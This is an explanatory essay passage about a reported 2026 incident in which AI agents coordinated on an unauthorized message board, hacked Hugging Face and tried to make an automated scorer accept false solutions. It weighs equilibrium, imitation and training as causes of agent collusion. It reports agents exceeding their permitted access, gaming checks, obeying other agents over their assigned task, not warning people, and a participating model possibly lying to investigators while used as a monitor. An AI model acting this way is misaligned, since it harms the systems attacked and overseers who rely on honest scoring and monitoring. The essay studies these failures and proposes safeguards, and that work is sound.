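In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior for the research nonprofit METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

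About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, many of them believed that their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept false solutions, and the attack grew out of this effort. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided the work among themselves. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments during the periods when it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts to others.

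Some agents gave up their own chance of success. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. It tried to delay, but then seems to have been persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Agents could also have checked one another by warning people. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer based on METR's data, reports that at least 20 agents asked themselves whether to take part in the attack or other cheating. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

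### Equilibrium, learning or imitation?

Equilibrium explains little of what Vaid observed. The agents worked on separate copies of each task, and none of them gained when another cheated, so they had no incentive to collude. An agent that only wanted the system to accept its work might still cheat once it learned how acceptance worked. That fits the finding that the sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 4 in 68 agents to 30 in 68. But such an agent should avoid a cheat it has just seen the system reject, and most agents copied the rejected cheat anyway.

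Imitation accounts for this better. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives the agents permission and that any visible cheat shows them a method. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission seems to play a part. But the 68% that remained suggests that many agents mainly needed an example. Learning can't explain changes within these experiments, because the models' parameters stayed fixed, but it may explain why some models were so much readier to cheat to begin with.

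Learning may have mattered more in the Hugging Face incident. Shivam reports that agents had already begun leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. If the notes raised their scores, training would have reinforced writing and following them, much as it can reinforce reward-seeking.

The sacrifices are harder to explain. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't make them. An agent that wanted the whole group to succeed might, and its sacrifice would be part of an equilibrium of a game in which all the agents share one payoff. Or the agent may have followed the instructions in a confident message, as a member of a human team might. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by sending the agent a request for a sacrifice that clearly gains the group nothing. An agent with a shared goal should refuse, while one imitating a human team member would often agree.

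The explanations call for different safeguards. If agents collude because it raises their payoffs, designers have to change the payoffs or stop the agents from making binding deals. If they collude through imitation, controlling what they see is more useful. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. The evidence favours imitation and habits learned in training as explanations for collusion among current agents. More capable agents may be better at working out which actions raise their payoffs, and equilibrium would then be a better guide to their behaviour.

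Under any of these explanations, adding more monitors may help less than it seems to. If each of two monitors misses 10% of sabotage and their mistakes are independent, only 1% gets past both. If they are copies that overlook the same things, 10% does, and if they cover for the agent they are watching, all of it may. AISI's list of open problems includes what exactly "independent" should mean for models that monitor one another. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced this question because they had far too many records to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have.
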